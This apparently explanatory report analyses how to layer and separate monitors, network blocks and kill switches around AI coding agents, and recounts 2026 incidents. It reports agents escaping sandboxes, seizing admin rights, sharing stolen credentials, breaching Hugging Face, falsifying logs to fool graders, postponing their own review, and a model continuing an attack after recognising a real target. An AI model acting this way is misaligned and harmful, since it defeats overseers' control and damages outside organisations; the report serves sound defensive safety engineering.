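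Goel and colleagues also tested AI judges, which are closer to transcript monitors. Nine judges marked other models' free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. The association remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This is a reason to worry about a transcript monitor built on the coding agent's own base model. But the evidence is only correlational, because nobody has found a way to make one model less similar to another without also changing how capable it is.

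Both studies concern older models, from generations such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, so their exact percentages are a poor guide to the monitors a company would use now. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested a more recent pool of 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest on the market that June. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Even a user who always knew which model to trust would therefore have solved only 94.8%, compared with 83.6% for the best single model.

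Chen's β is the rate at which every model is wrong, not the beta factor. This rate corresponds to the joint miss rate of monitors when one alarm is enough. In a smaller test, all 18 models failed on 5 of 63 difficult programming problems.

The form of the question greatly affected how often all the models failed together. Chen gave the models the same graduate-level science questions with and without multiple-choice options. On the 79 questions compared, at least one model always chose the right option, but without the options every model failed on 10. When there are only a few options, some model in a large group will probably guess correctly. Monitors that answer yes or no can also be right by luck, but a monitor that flags a theft by guessing will also flag a lot of harmless work.

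Chen also examined the usual shortcut, which is to estimate joint failure rates from how strongly errors correlate between pairs of models. A standard statistical model, fitted to the pairwise correlations on the mathematics problems, predicted that all 67 models would fail together 2.1% of the time, less than half the true rate. The prediction was right for pairs but became worse as the group grew. Chen proves that no formula based on pairs can solve this problem, because groups of three or more can have identical pairwise results but different joint failure rates, as in the last two columns of the table above. Eckhardt and Lee had already doubted in 1985 that one correlation coefficient could describe joint failures.

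The error would probably be much smaller with three or four monitors than with 67. But the company can avoid it by running every monitor on the same harmful actions and counting the actions that all of them miss.

Chen found that asking one model the same question repeatedly gave errors with a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy, so running the same monitor twice probably adds little. Chen also found that majority votes among three models of unequal quality did worse on average than the best of the three, by 10 percentage points on the harder of two question sets, so here too it may be better to let a good monitor raise the alarm by itself.

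Chen's paper is a single-author preprint from a company, and its headline figure rests on only 17 problems. The 95% confidence interval for the joint failure rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The models were answering exam questions, not looking for sabotage, and the questions weren't designed to fool them.

Small counts will limit a company's own tests in the same way. To show with 95% confidence that two monitors jointly miss less than 0.25% of harmful actions, the company would need about 1,200 test actions with no joint misses. Testing can't practically confirm very low rates. If two monitors each fail once in ten thousand actions, and do so independently, they fail together once in a hundred million, and confirming that would take about 300 million tests. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that there is no feasible way to validate independence between diverse AI components, and no strong reason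 to believe in it.

### A block that is possibly perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that two layers fail independently. It works when one layer is so simple that it may contain no faults. The idea came from the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system ran about 100,000 lines of software, and assessors accepted that it would sometimes fail, though the requirement was no more than one failure in a thousand demands. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, so its designers could plausibly have claimed that it had no design faults.

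Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel *possibly perfect*. "Perfect" means that it will never fail in the critical way, however long it is in use. Let p(A) be the probability that the complex channel fails on a given demand, and p(B) the probability that the simple channel is not perfect. The argument runs as follows:

1. If the simple channel is perfect, the pair cannot fail. A joint failure requires both that the complex channel fails and that the simple one is imperfect.
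2. Assume the worst about an imperfect simple channel, namely that it fails every time the complex channel does.
3. Imperfection is a fixed property of the simple channel, the same on every demand. Knowing that the complex channel has failed on this particular demand therefore gives no information about it.
4. The probability that both fail is therefore at most p(A) × p(B).

Variation in difficulty invalidates the calculation for two fallible monitors, but not the calculation here. A hard case makes the complex channel more likely to fail, but it doesn't affect whether the other channel is perfect.

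For the coding agent, the simple channel would be the network block, and the complex one would be the whole alarm route. Suppose the two monitors jointly miss 1.69% of thefts and the responder acts in time on 90% of the alarms. The alarm route then fails 11.5% of the time. If the company puts the chance of a flaw in the block at 5%, the probability that a theft succeeds is at most 11.5% × 5%, or 0.58%. A third monitor like the other two would lower this only to 0.53%, while a responder who acted in time on 95% of alarms would lower it to 0.33%.

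This favours a simple block over another learned monitor. A 5% chance that the block is flawed can be multiplied directly by the other layers' failure rate, but a monitor's 5% miss rate cannot, because it may miss the same things as the other monitors. A learned model is also a poor candidate for perfection, since nobody can inspect it and rule out a fault. An engineer can check a short list of firewall rules line by line, and perhaps prove it correct.

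The 5% is a degree of belief that this one block has the flaw, not the share of the time that it leaks. If the block has the flaw, the company may be relying entirely on its alarm route without knowing it, and 11.5% of thefts could succeed. Averaging over the chance of a flaw is a sensible way to compare designs, but the average is less reassuring to a company with only one cluster.

The bound also needs a figure for the alarm route, and nuclear regulators have stated that no method quantifies an AI component's failure probability. Littlewood and Rushby think testing can support claims down to about one failure in ten thousand, provided each kind of test case comes up as often as it would in real use. No one knows how often a future agent might attempt each kind of action. An agent could also undermine step 3. If it finds a hole in the block, it can focus on evading the monitors, which makes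 the alarm route more likely to fail when the block is imperfect. The safer figure for p(A) is therefore the failure rate against an agent that already knows a way through the block.

### Where the argument stops

A proof of correctness shows only that a system meets its specification, and the specification can be wrong. The company might prove that its firewall refuses every connection to an unapproved address and still lose the code through the approved storage service. Littlewood and Rushby therefore distinguish being perfect from having a valid proof. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) lists the hazards that can undermine formal verification and proposes how much weight an assessor should give each.

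A wrong configuration has the same effect. Perfection in Littlewood and Rushby's sense covers the whole design and implementation of the channel, so a firewall with flawless software is still imperfect if someone has added a rule that lets everything out. The estimate therefore needs revisiting every time the platform team grants an exception, and the 5% that was reasonable in January may be far too low by June. Littlewood and Rushby's calculation leaves out hardware failures, which they consider small and better understood. A company using an ordinary firewall would have to add the chance that it crashes and lets traffic through.

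Some causes can defeat both channels at once. Littlewood and Rushby allow for these by adding a term, C, so that the probability of joint failure is at most about C + p(A) × p(B). For a protection system whose two channels share almost nothing, they suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value of C. The coding agent's layers all take their settings from one repository, so the company could hardly claim a value that low. If it set C at 1%, the total would be nearly 1.6%, mostly from shared causes. Further work on the monitors would then be largely wasted until someone had dealt with the layers' shared dependence on the repository.

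An assessor's doubts about the two channels can also be connected. If the monitors do badly in testing, she may suspect that the safety team misunderstood the threat, and so trust the block less. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, but this dependence between beliefs remains. Littlewood and Rushby make C large enough to account for it, though how large is a matter of judgement.

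The most serious restriction is that many harms cannot be prevented by a simple guard. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain volume of airspace. Conventional navigation equipment can check that, whatever the AI pilot is doing. A self-driving car is much harder to guard, because the guard needs its own AI to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles. Copying code out of a cluster is like the aircraft case, since a firewall can block the connection whatever its purpose. Corruption of research data is harder to prevent, as with the car, because a harmful edit and a useful one may use the same command.

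Sometimes the company can change the task so that a simple block becomes possible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own track, where it would not need sophisticated AI perception. Similarly, if staff copy the software packages that the coding agent needs into the cluster beforehand, the agent has no reason to connect to anything outside it. The firewall then needs only one rule, which refuses every connection, so staff don't have to write exceptions that could contain mistakes.

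## Separating oversight from the system it watches

A company can remove many of the shared items in its dependency table by moving an oversight layer further from the agent. A software layer such as the transcript monitor can run in roughly six places. The closest is inside the same *process* as the agent's software, meaning the same running program with the same memory. The most distant is hardware that another organisation controls.

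| Where the monitor runs | Shared causes this removes | Shared causes that remain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same process | None | Any crash, memory fault or bad library | Almost nothing |
| Separate process | Crashes and most memory faults in the agent's program | Operating system, administrator account, disk, processor time | A little memory and processing |
| Separate virtual machine | Most operating-system faults | The software that runs the virtual machines, the processor, the power supply | Some lost speed, and a second operating system to maintain |
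| Separate host (its own computer) | Hardware faults, exhausted memory, escapes from a virtual machine | Cluster network, company login, often the power supply | A second computer |
| Separate network with its own login | Overload, stolen passwords, intruders moving between machines | Staff, site, suppliers, the link that carries the logs | Extra equipment and slower maintenance |
| Another organisation's hardware | Administrators, staff, the developer's commercial pressures | The agent's output, and perhaps the supplier or the base model | Contracts, confidentiality risks, slow repairs |

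A check inside the agent's process can block a command before it runs, with almost no delay. That makes it useful against honest mistakes, but whatever corrupts the agent's program can corrupt the check too, so the company shouldn't count it as an independent layer.

A monitor running as a separate process is safe from the agent only while the agent lacks administrator rights on that machine. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 two of its agents obtained such rights on the virtual machines that hosted their sandboxes. The agents could then have altered or switched off any monitor running there as an ordinary process.

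Virtual machines are stronger, but they also have flaws. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes tests in which OpenAI had agents attack its training environment. The agents found ways to escape their virtual machines and to pass messages to each other through a shared processor. OpenAI says it has fixed flaws in several virtual machines. Moving the monitor to a separate host means it no longer shares a processor with the system it watches.

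For the coding agent, a separate host is probably the best value of the six. The transcript monitor currently runs on server 7, where the agent's jobs might also run. A dedicated server would cost little compared with the cluster. The log detector needs its own server too, or a single hardware fault could still stop both monitors.

If another organisation runs a monitor, no engineer at the developer can raise its threshold to meet a deadline. OpenAI's recent agreements with outside assessors provide only partial separation. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to some of OpenAI's models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The assessors judge independently of OpenAI but depend on its systems for much of their evidence.

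Separating two systems in one way doesn't always separate them in others. Two organisations that rent servers in the same data centre may share a power supply, while two computers in different buildings of one company would not. A monitor built on the agent's base model has the same blind spots as the agent wherever it runs.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The network block is also an oversight layer, and several such blocks failed in 2026. The most serious case began when OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Each agent worked in a container, a sandbox that packages a program with its files but normally shares the host's operating system. Separate network controls were supposed to keep the agents off the internet. Software both confined the agents and controlled what they could connect to, so the assumed barrier was logical rather than physical.

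The agents still needed to install software packages. OpenAI gave them an internal service that held copies of public packages, so that the containers would not have to contact the internet themselves. But the service could reach the internet, so it was connected to both sides of the barrier.

From 8 July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package service to get online. On 9 July, the network controls blocked a direct connection from an agent that had already broken out of its sandbox, but the agent then got out through the package service. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They ran code on 41 parts of its production system and downloaded four private code repositories.

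The package service also connected test runs that should have been isolated. Agents in different runs used it to exchange messages, tools and stolen login details, so a discovery in one sandbox soon spread to others. Adding more sandboxes that used the same service would not have prevented this.

Repairing the service did not stop agents from exploiting it either. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control over it. Staff took the compromised copy offline, blocked the vulnerable paths and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July, but a day later agents were exploiting a different flaw. After the break-in, OpenAI removed the service from that environment.

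Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents did not need access to a caching proxy, a service that fetches and stores outside material. OpenAI said that some work needed packages or browsing, and that it had balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. Copying the packages in beforehand might have met much of that need without a live connection.

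In a related test run, agents took control of a cluster and created connections that could have exposed part of OpenAI's internal systems to internet traffic. They could do this because they had obtained credentials that let them change the network's settings.

OpenAI concluded that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent, and that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. It now requires high-risk model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. The sandbox and the cluster each have a separate layer of network isolation, and further controls are meant to stop the agents from changing their own network boundaries.

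OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new design should not let a single compromised workload or supporting service open a path to the internet. The package service would have failed that test. The two network layers could also fail it if they took their rules from the same repository or trusted the same administrator account.

To make these changes, OpenAI paused much of its research on advanced models, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. In mid-August, a significant number of jobs involving its upcoming Astra model had yet to move to the stricter environment.

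### Tests that were online by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations.

The assumed barrier was the test machines' lack of internet access, which Anthropic had described to the models in their instructions. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, the machines were online, so the models did not have to break out of anything. This barrier was logical too, since it depended on the machines' configuration, which was wrong.

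In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional target, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. It continued after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An internal research model broke into another company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

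The earliest incident was in April, and neither company noticed the open connection until late July. Only about one run in 23,500 led to a break-in, so thousands of runs passed without revealing that the barrier was missing. A clean record is therefore poor evidence that a barrier exists if nothing has tested it.

Anthropic concluded that test environments, including its suppliers', need the same security standards as its other systems. Carefully checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the mistake sooner. The company considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models believed they were in a simulation and used an open path, whereas OpenAI's models exploited a new flaw.

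Trying to open an outside website from each test machine would probably have exposed Anthropic's mistake within minutes. The same check would not have revealed an unknown flaw in OpenAI's package service, so the company needs a second barrier for that kind of failure, one that doesn't depend on the first.

Both companies had also switched off safeguards from their public products to measure what the models could do without them. Anthropic acknowledges that this is safe only if the test is properly contained. The companies were willing to remove these safeguards because they trusted the containment, so few other protections remained when it failed.

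Anthropic had kept its test machines separate from its sensitive internal systems and customer data. This limited what the models could do to Anthropic but did not protect the three outside organisations. Involving a second company had not made the barrier safer either, and had created another chance for a misunderstanding about who was responsible for what.

### OpenAI's containment in November 2026

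After the July incident, OpenAI cut off live internet access during training for its frontier (most advanced) models. Models instead practise browsing in an "offline world", a stored and indexed collection of web pages. On 20 September, a model in training got out of the offline world. It exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI halted frontier training and resumed it on 1 October.

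OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how, during the halt, the company had teams of agents search its research environments for weaknesses. The agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from the company's monitors. This is encouraging, but weaker than finding no route at all. Because the result depends on both the barrier and the monitors, it doesn't show how well the barrier would hold if the monitors failed.

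OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the design that followed, which combines sandboxes with restricted permissions, virtual machines, and a perimeter of network and cloud controls around the cluster. Frontier training takes place without live internet access. OpenAI says it learned from July that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

This is a better arrangement than the one that failed in July, because an agent that escapes its sandbox should still have to get past a virtual machine and a network perimeter. But these are all logical barriers, and in September one wrong setting was enough to open the training environment, which was supposed to be offline.

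Complete physical separation from outside networks, known as an air gap, would remove that kind of mistake, but it would be a heavy burden. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that, according to former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, companies would have to station research teams at their data centres. He doubted that the extra safety would justify the burden. Training environments also change constantly. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who said that thousands of researchers build, modify and test them.

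Blocking internet access while leaving researchers connected is a compromise, and other developers are taking similar steps. Anthropic began limiting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy in October. OpenAI plans to keep its restriction until better safeguards justify broader access, but has not said how good those safeguards must be.

The offline rule also covers only part of a model's life. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of the November policy, explains that staff can later give a model wider access to the internet, workplace chat, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's training, other safeguards and live monitoring. A coding agent that does everyday work for a company's researchers is at this later stage, so the training rules would not protect against it.

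### Separating what the monitor reads

A monitor can run on its own server and still get all its information from the agent. If the agent's own program writes the record of its actions, it can leave things out, by accident or on purpose. It is safer for the software that carries out the agent's commands to record each one outside the sandbox.

The July incident provides some support for this. OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to erase or falsify their outputs and message logs to deceive the automatic graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive.

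A *write-only log* protects records after they are written. The cluster can add entries but can't read, change or delete them, because the storage server accepts only requests to add new ones. Numbering the entries makes gaps visible, and limiting their size and frequency stops the agent from filling the disk. The log doesn't ensure that entries are true, so if the agent submits a false explanation, the log will preserve it.

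A *one-way data link*, also called a data diode, enforces a similar restriction in hardware. A common design uses an optical fibre with a light source at the sending end and only a light sensor at the receiving end. Data can travel from the cluster to the monitor but not back, whatever software either side runs. The agent can't use this link to log in to the monitor's server, read its alarm thresholds or find out whether an attack on it has worked. The agent could still send data that crashes the monitor, so the software that reads the logs should be simple and strict about what it accepts.

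The same restriction prevents the monitor from requesting another copy of a missing record, so the cluster may need to send important records twice. The cluster should also send a short message at regular intervals, even when nothing is happening, so that the monitor can distinguish an idle agent from a broken link.

The direction of the link also matters, because a link that carries logs out of the cluster can carry out stolen code too. If the monitor's network is connected to the internet, the company may have created a new escape route by setting up the monitor.

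Ordinary logging connections have already caused this sort of problem. After July, OpenAI reduced the connections from its training environment but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI's testing agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, which gave them limited internet access. A one-way link would have blocked replies from websites, but not necessarily an outgoing leak. The monitor's network should therefore have no internet connection either, and its outgoing alarm can be a short, fixed message containing no text from the agent.

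The company can't completely separate a monitor's input from the agent, because the monitor must read something the agent produced to provide any information about the agent. The company can only choose how much control the agent has over that input.

An agent can write anything in an explanation, but it has less freedom in its commands because they have to work. The byte counts in the network logs depend on what the agent does, not on what it writes. OpenAI also uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it generates text. The agent still produces this activity, though not as a message to the monitor, and training could change it in ways the detector no longer recognises.

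Inputs that are harder to manipulate often reveal less. A responder can't tell a backup from a theft by the byte count, but may find the purpose written in the transcript. The company can check the transcript against the network logs. If an upload is 2 gigabytes in the transcript but 40 gigabytes in the logs, the responder should be told, however convincing the explanation is.

### Separating the computation

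Moving the monitor's computation is mostly a question of cost. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference compute it covered (the computing power models use to produce output), though the figure varied widely between types of work. Dedicated servers would probably cost more than this suggests, because they need spare capacity for busy periods and the agents can't use that capacity the rest of the time.

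The agent and its monitor may be able to share a pool of model servers, since a failure of the whole pool would stop the agent's model too. Overload is more dangerous, because the agent's requests may get through while the monitor's wait in a queue. Giving the monitor's requests priority would reduce this risk without a second pool. Priority would not help against a flaw that let the agent take over the servers, so the monitor needs its own servers to guard against that.

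The monitor's instructions, thresholds and model files need protection too. An agent that can edit them from the cluster doesn't need to attack the server the monitor runs on. In the running example, this means moving the monitor's settings out of the repository that all four layers share and allowing only the safety team to change them.

### Separating the means of stopping

OpenAI's *Control Room* introduces a way to stop agents by cutting them off at the inference engine, the software that runs an agent's model and generates its output. The model needs this engine for every further step, so the stop does not rely on the agent's own program.

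*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how to stop a research job at the inference engine. Each job receives an identifier, which it sends with every request to the engine. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. When a monitoring system or a researcher ends the job, the engine starts refusing its requests within 35 seconds. This doesn't depend on the researchers' own code, which matters because that code is spread across many projects and changes often, while the inference engines are fewer and more uniform.

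If Control Room goes down, the engines refuse all requests, so the agents stop instead of running unsupervised. But one fault could then halt research across the company, which would create pressure to add a bypass that an agent might also use.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a job may continue after the model is cut off, but without further output from the model. In the running example, a copying program that the agent started a minute earlier could continue until it had sent the last file. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent results on how the system performs under different conditions.

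The company therefore needs another way to stop the run, one that acts somewhere else, such as a relay that cuts power to the agent's servers or disconnects their network cable. A relay with its own line and key would not depend on the cluster network or the company login, as the responder's current stop command does.

If logs travel over a one-way link, the stop signal needs a separate line because it has to travel in the opposite direction. This line can be very simple, since it carries only one message. The safest version sends a constant signal that keeps the servers connected, so that a cut wire or a dead transmitter also stops the agent, although a loose connector could then stop it unnecessarily.

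## Detecting and stopping a failure that separation did not prevent

When separation fails, the company depends on active mitigation, which has three steps: detecting that something may be wrong, assessing the alarm and stopping the agent. Together they must take less time than the failure needs to do harm:

detection time + assessment time + stopping time < time to harm

Both sides count from the start of the failure, not from the alarm.

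Suppose the coding agent gets past the firewall and begins copying 40 gigabytes of unreleased code to an outside server. The monitor raises an alarm after 15 minutes, the responder takes 10 minutes to decide that this is a theft, and stopping the agent takes another 35 seconds. At 1 gigabit per second, the agent finishes copying in under five and a half minutes, about 20 minutes before it is stopped. If the company limits the cluster's outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, the copy takes 53 minutes, and the agent is stopped with slightly more than half of the code still uncopied. The speed limit can't prevent the theft by itself, but it gives the monitor and responder time to interrupt it.

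The company also has to decide what counts as harm. If the most valuable file is in the first gigabyte sent, it leaves the cluster within 80 seconds even at the lower speed, and no human responder could prevent that.

Typical times are a poor guide to whether a design meets the condition. A monitor that checks every 30 minutes finds a failure after 15 minutes on average, but it can take the full 30. A responder who usually answers within three minutes may take an hour on a Sunday. The company needs to know how often the total exceeds the time available.

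### Checks before an action and review afterwards

The company can avoid this race for some actions by holding each one until a monitor approves it. The harm can't begin while the action is waiting, so a slow check delays the action without making it less safe.

Checking every command this way would be slow. If each check takes two seconds and the agent issues 1,000 commands, the checks add 33 minutes to the job. If the company holds only the 20 commands that could do immediate and irreversible damage, such as deleting data or opening an outside connection, the checks add 40 seconds.

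A check on one command can also miss harm that builds up over many. An agent might send out code in small pieces over several hours, with no single transfer large enough to look suspicious. A later review can cover the whole sequence, so it is still useful when the company checks risky commands in advance. OpenAI likewise lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate measures.

OpenAI now reviews its own coding agents' work sooner than it did at the start of the year. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in March the company reviewed sessions after they had ended. By late October, it was reviewing them at the end of each turn, when the agent returns control to the user. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that the company also reviews them whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more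 text. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. These reviews still happen after the fact and would usually be too late to stop a five-minute theft.

The end of a turn is a poor trigger for review because the agent decides when its turn ends. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, tested OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports their finding that an agent could postpone its review indefinitely by continuing to work. They also found that about 10% of the traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that should have been monitored may have gone unreviewed between May and July.

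METR and Redwood examined the version in use until 21 July, and OpenAI could withhold information it considered confidential. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses. Checks at fixed intervals would address the most worrying weakness, because the agent could no longer control how long detection takes.

### How often the three steps fail

Suppose the monitor misses 5% of harmful actions. The responder fails to handle 10% of the genuine alarms in time, because she is asleep, dismisses them or takes too long. Finally, 1% of stop commands don't work. All three steps have to succeed, which happens with probability

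0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 = 84.6%

The probability of failure on demand is therefore 15.4%. Adding the three failure rates gives 16%, which is close enough for a rough estimate.

| Improvement | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 15.4% |
| Halve the monitor's misses, to 2.5% | 13.1% |
| Halve the alarms not handled in time, to 5% | 10.7% |
| Halve the failed stop commands, to 0.5% | 14.9% |
| Make the monitor perfect | 10.9% |
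| Handle every alarm in time | 6.0% |
| Make the stop command perfect | 14.5% |

With these invented figures, halving the responder's failures helps slightly more than a perfect monitor would. A company might easily spend its budget on a better monitor anyway, because it can test a monitor on stored transcripts, whereas improving the response means paying people to work at night.

Multiplying these rates works even if the steps don't fail independently, as long as the company measures each rate on the cases that reach that step. The 10% must therefore be measured on real thefts that the monitor has flagged, which may be harder to judge than ordinary alarms. A stop command that works on 99% of well-behaved programs may also work less often on programs that have overloaded their servers.

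Improving one step can also make another worse. If the company makes the monitor more sensitive, the monitor's misses might fall to 2.5%, but the extra false alarms might raise the responder's failures to 15%. The overall failure rate would then be 18.0%, higher than before the change.

### OpenAI's monitoring system

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a working system of this kind. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what the company intends, such as deceiving users, acting without authorisation or manipulating a test. The system has four automated layers, with human responders behind them:

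- Layer 0 consists of *activation probes*, small classifiers that look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, at the cost of false alarms.
- Layer 1 is a reviewing model, which reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
- Layer 2 is an investigating agent, which reconstructs what happened from the available transcripts and can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence.
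- Layer 3 compares the transcripts with network logs, other system records and past incidents, then decides whether to alert a person. OpenAI uses it for sensitive work, such as training runs, evaluations and internal Codex use.

This order saves computing power because the probes, which use little of it, screen most of the traffic, and only suspicious cases go to the more compute-intensive investigator. Frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go directly to the reviewing model.

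Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, has also reported promising results with probes. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating at a task. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal in real time.

OpenAI's design offers less redundancy than four separate alarms would, because a case normally reaches a person only if every stage on its route passes it on. If each of four stages passed on 95% of the genuine cases it received, only about 81% would reach a responder. The later stages reduce false alarms, but they can't recover a case that an earlier stage has dismissed.

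The exception is a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag, which OpenAI sends to the reviewing model anyway, partly because it is still assessing whether the probes recognise unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. This sample recovers only one in twenty of the probes' misses, so it barely lowers the miss rate. It is mainly useful for revealing what the probes overlook. If one kind of misbehaviour got past them 59 times, there would be a 95% chance that the sample included at least one instance, though the reviewing model would still have to recognise it.

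The network logs are harder for an agent to falsify than its transcript, but in NDTV Profit's account, the comparison with the logs comes late in the sequence. A theft with an innocent-looking transcript might never reach that step. The running example avoids this weakness because its log detector raises its own alarms. OpenAI may have similar alarms elsewhere in its security systems, but a company that copied the four layers would need to add one.

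The monitors also share a developer with the agents they watch. According to Diario TI, monitors built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that part of the advantage came from tuning the monitor's instructions for Sol. It did not publish the detection rates, so outsiders can't replace the invented 5% in the calculation above with a real figure.

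When alerts are switched on, high-priority security alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. Some critical alerts pause the affected work automatically. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a monitor can also order a stop through Control Room, which cuts agents off at the inference engine. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the engines store permissions for a short time, and OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

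Human response covers much less of OpenAI's work than monitoring does. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can reach a responder at any hour. OpenAI limits alerts from other work to working hours, and has switched them off for internal Codex traffic, because there are too many false alarms. It still monitors all internal Codex use, which is the closest match to the running example.

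OpenAI monitors some of its customers' use of its most capable models and can pause a suspicious conversation, but it does not routinely send these cases to its own reviewers. Business customers can have alerts sent to their security teams. A company that rents its coding agent from OpenAI therefore still has to provide someone to respond.

### The replay and the September incident

OpenAI tested the new system on the recorded behaviour of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes OpenAI as saying that responders would have had time to interrupt the agents well before they reached any outside service.

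Part of the improvement is wider monitoring. In July, OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running on the cybersecurity tests where the incident began. The company now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) that involves a model at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

The times come from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company has published a check of them. OpenAI had also studied the replayed incident in detail before it improved the monitors, so the result gives little information about how they would handle an attack that unfolded differently.

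The replay also did not test the human response. OpenAI's staff had caught agents in control of the package service before the break-in, but their repair did not keep the agents out. An earlier alarm would have prevented the break-in only if it had led to a more thorough repair.

The alarm might also have gone unread for a while. The July agents were taking part in an evaluation, and OpenAI now limits alerts from evaluations to working hours. Thirty hours is more than enough to cover a weekday night, but if an office closes at 6 p.m. on Friday and opens at 9 a.m. on Monday, an alert could go unread for 63 hours, unless it was a type that pauses the work automatically.

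On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet through a network misconfiguration. This incident is better evidence because it was a live failure that staff weren't expecting. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* notes that the team could investigate while the training run was still under way.

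Monitoring limited the breach, but only after the model had contacted an outside chatbot, and 18 minutes would have been too long to stop the fast theft described earlier. The failure also happened during frontier training, the only type of work with alerts around the clock. The same failure in an ordinary evaluation at night might not have been dealt with until morning.

OpenAI can get more varied evidence by provoking new failures. Its *How we measure alignment*, published in December, describes auditor agents that alter tasks and environments to find ways to make a model misbehave. Their attempts also test whether the safeguards would detect and contain the misbehaviour. The company acknowledges that its monitors may still miss some cases.

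### False alarms and unanswered alerts

When failures are rare, most alarms are false even if the monitor is fairly accurate. Suppose the company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, of which one is harmful, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 100 false alarms a day, so only about one alarm in a hundred is genuine. Assessing the false alarms would take nearly 17 hours a day at ten minutes each.

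The company can recognise this problem from records showing that responders dismiss nearly every alarm and spend less and less time on each. A second stage like OpenAI's investigating agent can help. If it removed 95% of the false alarms and lost 2% of the genuine ones, the responder would have about five false alarms a day. The two stages together would have a miss rate of 6.9%, up from 5% for the first stage alone, but adding the second stage would be worthwhile if the lighter workload cut the responder's failures from 10% to about 8% or less.

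Unanswered alerts are harder to notice, because most of them are false and nothing happens when people ignore them. The company should record how long people take to answer each alert, including which alerts they never answer. It can also plant a realistic test alert at an inconvenient hour and see whether anyone responds.

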